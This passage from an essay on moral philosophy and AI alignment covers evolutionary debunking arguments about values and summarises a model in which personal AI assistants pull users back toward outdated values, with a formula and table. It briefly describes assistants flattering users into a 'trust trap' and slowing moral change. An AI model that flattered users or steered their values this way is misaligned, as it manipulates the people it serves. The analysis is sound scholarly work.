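5. So either people know almost nothing about value, or value depends on what people already care about. Street accepts the second conclusion.

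Charles Darwin illustrated the first step by writing that if humans lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

The same reasoning casts doubt on values that institutions created. If a norm spread because its followers won wars, or because bishops ran the schools, that process had no obvious tendency to favour true values either. Opposition to slavery is a hard case for this reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christian universalism, the belief that all people are equal before God, helped to end slavery. They also suggest that this belief may have helped Christianity to spread by giving Christians a reason to convert foreigners. The history is open to dispute, since many Christians used scripture to defend slavery, and the people who overthrew it in Haiti did not need a doctrine to want their freedom. But even if Yudkowsky and Soares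 are right, few people would conclude that their own objection to slavery is unfounded.

Neither those who prefer institutions nor those who trust drives can use Street's argument against the other side, whether to dismiss drives as mere biology or learned values as indoctrination. Institutions may have one advantage, because some, such as courts, make people give reasons and answer objections. That helps only if at least some of the values people reason from are sound.

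The realist David Enoch replies that if survival is generally good, evolution would have pushed people towards roughly true beliefs about value, because it favoured beliefs that help them survive. Street objects that this assumes a value in order to defend our knowledge of values. Realists can answer that nobody can check their eyesight without eventually relying on their senses, either. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, also realists, argue that reason can support principles that selection would not have favoured, such as giving a stranger's interests the same weight as one's own. If so, the debunking argument would count against favouring one's family but not against impartial concern. The Christian example makes this harder to maintain, because it offers a cultural explanation for impartial concern.

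Constructivists, including Street, think that people's values need not match any independent standard. A person's reasons follow from what that person already values, and people criticise one value in the light of others. A value's origin then matters only if it conflicts with something the person cares about. A woman who fasts on Fridays might learn that early Christians chose that day partly to differ from their Jewish neighbours. She might give up the fast because she dislikes that motive, or keep it because it has come to express her devotion. Street accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a torturer whose values were perfectly consistent would have no reason to stop. Christine Korsgaard tries to avoid this by arguing that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity and therefore everyone else's, though many critics doubt that the second follows from the first.

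The dispute affects what designers can expect of an AI system. If realists are right, a sufficiently capable system might discover moral truths that people have missed, but it might not care about them. If Street is right, a system that starts from different values could reflect flawlessly and still reach values that people would hate. Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness depended on accidents. They guess that our ancestors learned to predict one another by using their own brains as models, which is why people wince at someone else's injury. An AI system that learns to predict people without using itself as a model would not necessarily react that way. They also doubt that developers could simply raise an AI like a child, because human culture had its effects on creatures with human brains.

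### Fixed targets and changing values

People's values change, so a target that suits them now may not suit them later. Smart and colleagues classed 53 per cent of the papers they read as treating values as static, but the figure is unreliable because pairs of readers agreed on this question only 51 per cent of the time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is more useful because it models what might go wrong.

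In the model, everyone has a personal AI assistant that keeps a picture of its user's values and updates it as they change. Conditions also change, and with them the values that would serve people best. People learn from experience and move towards those values, while the assistant pulls them back towards its somewhat outdated picture of them. If the best values move at a steady speed *v*, people end up behind them by

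(*v* ÷ *w*) × (1 + *α* ÷ *λ*),

where *w* is how fast people learn from experience, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls, and *λ* is how fast it updates its picture. With the model's default settings for the other quantities (*v* = 0.002, *w* = 0.05 and *λ* = 0.1), the formula gives:

| Assistant's pull (*α*) | How far people lag behind the best values | Gap between people and the assistant's picture |
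|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

People might not notice, because they judge the assistant by how well it understands them, and the last column shows that it understands them equally well in every row. So they keep using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, which is harder to escape when the assistant flatters its users.

Institutions may slow down too if they follow what people value. If they adjust at the same rate as people learn, change proceeds at a fraction of the speed that outside conditions alone would produce: half when assistants exert no pull, a third when *α* is 0.1, and a seventh when *α* is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this effect double stagnation.

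These results depend heavily on the assumption that an assistant only pulls people towards their past. A real assistant might also tell people about new evidence or arguments, and so speed up change. The model also has no births or deaths, although values often change as children grow up under new institutions.

Tomašev and colleagues model norms as changing for the better, though they acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that attachment to older values might then protect people. They suggest weakening an assistant's influence when its user falls behind changing norms, and having the assistant update its picture faster. But the assistant would need to know which values now serve people best, and advocates of drives, norms and ideals disagree about that.

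An extension of the model adds values that the developer sets for every assistant. These pull everyone towards a common centre and make groups less distinct, even when the groups have little contact. This risk should be smaller the fewer values a developer fixes, which is a reason to prefer a short list of minimum values to a detailed constitution. An assistant that follows current norms could cause a different problem if people start to learn what is normal from assistants, which learned it from people. Yudkowsky's proposal was meant partly to leave room for moral growth, but an AI system that carried out the extrapolation once and then enforced the result would fix people's values just as firmly.
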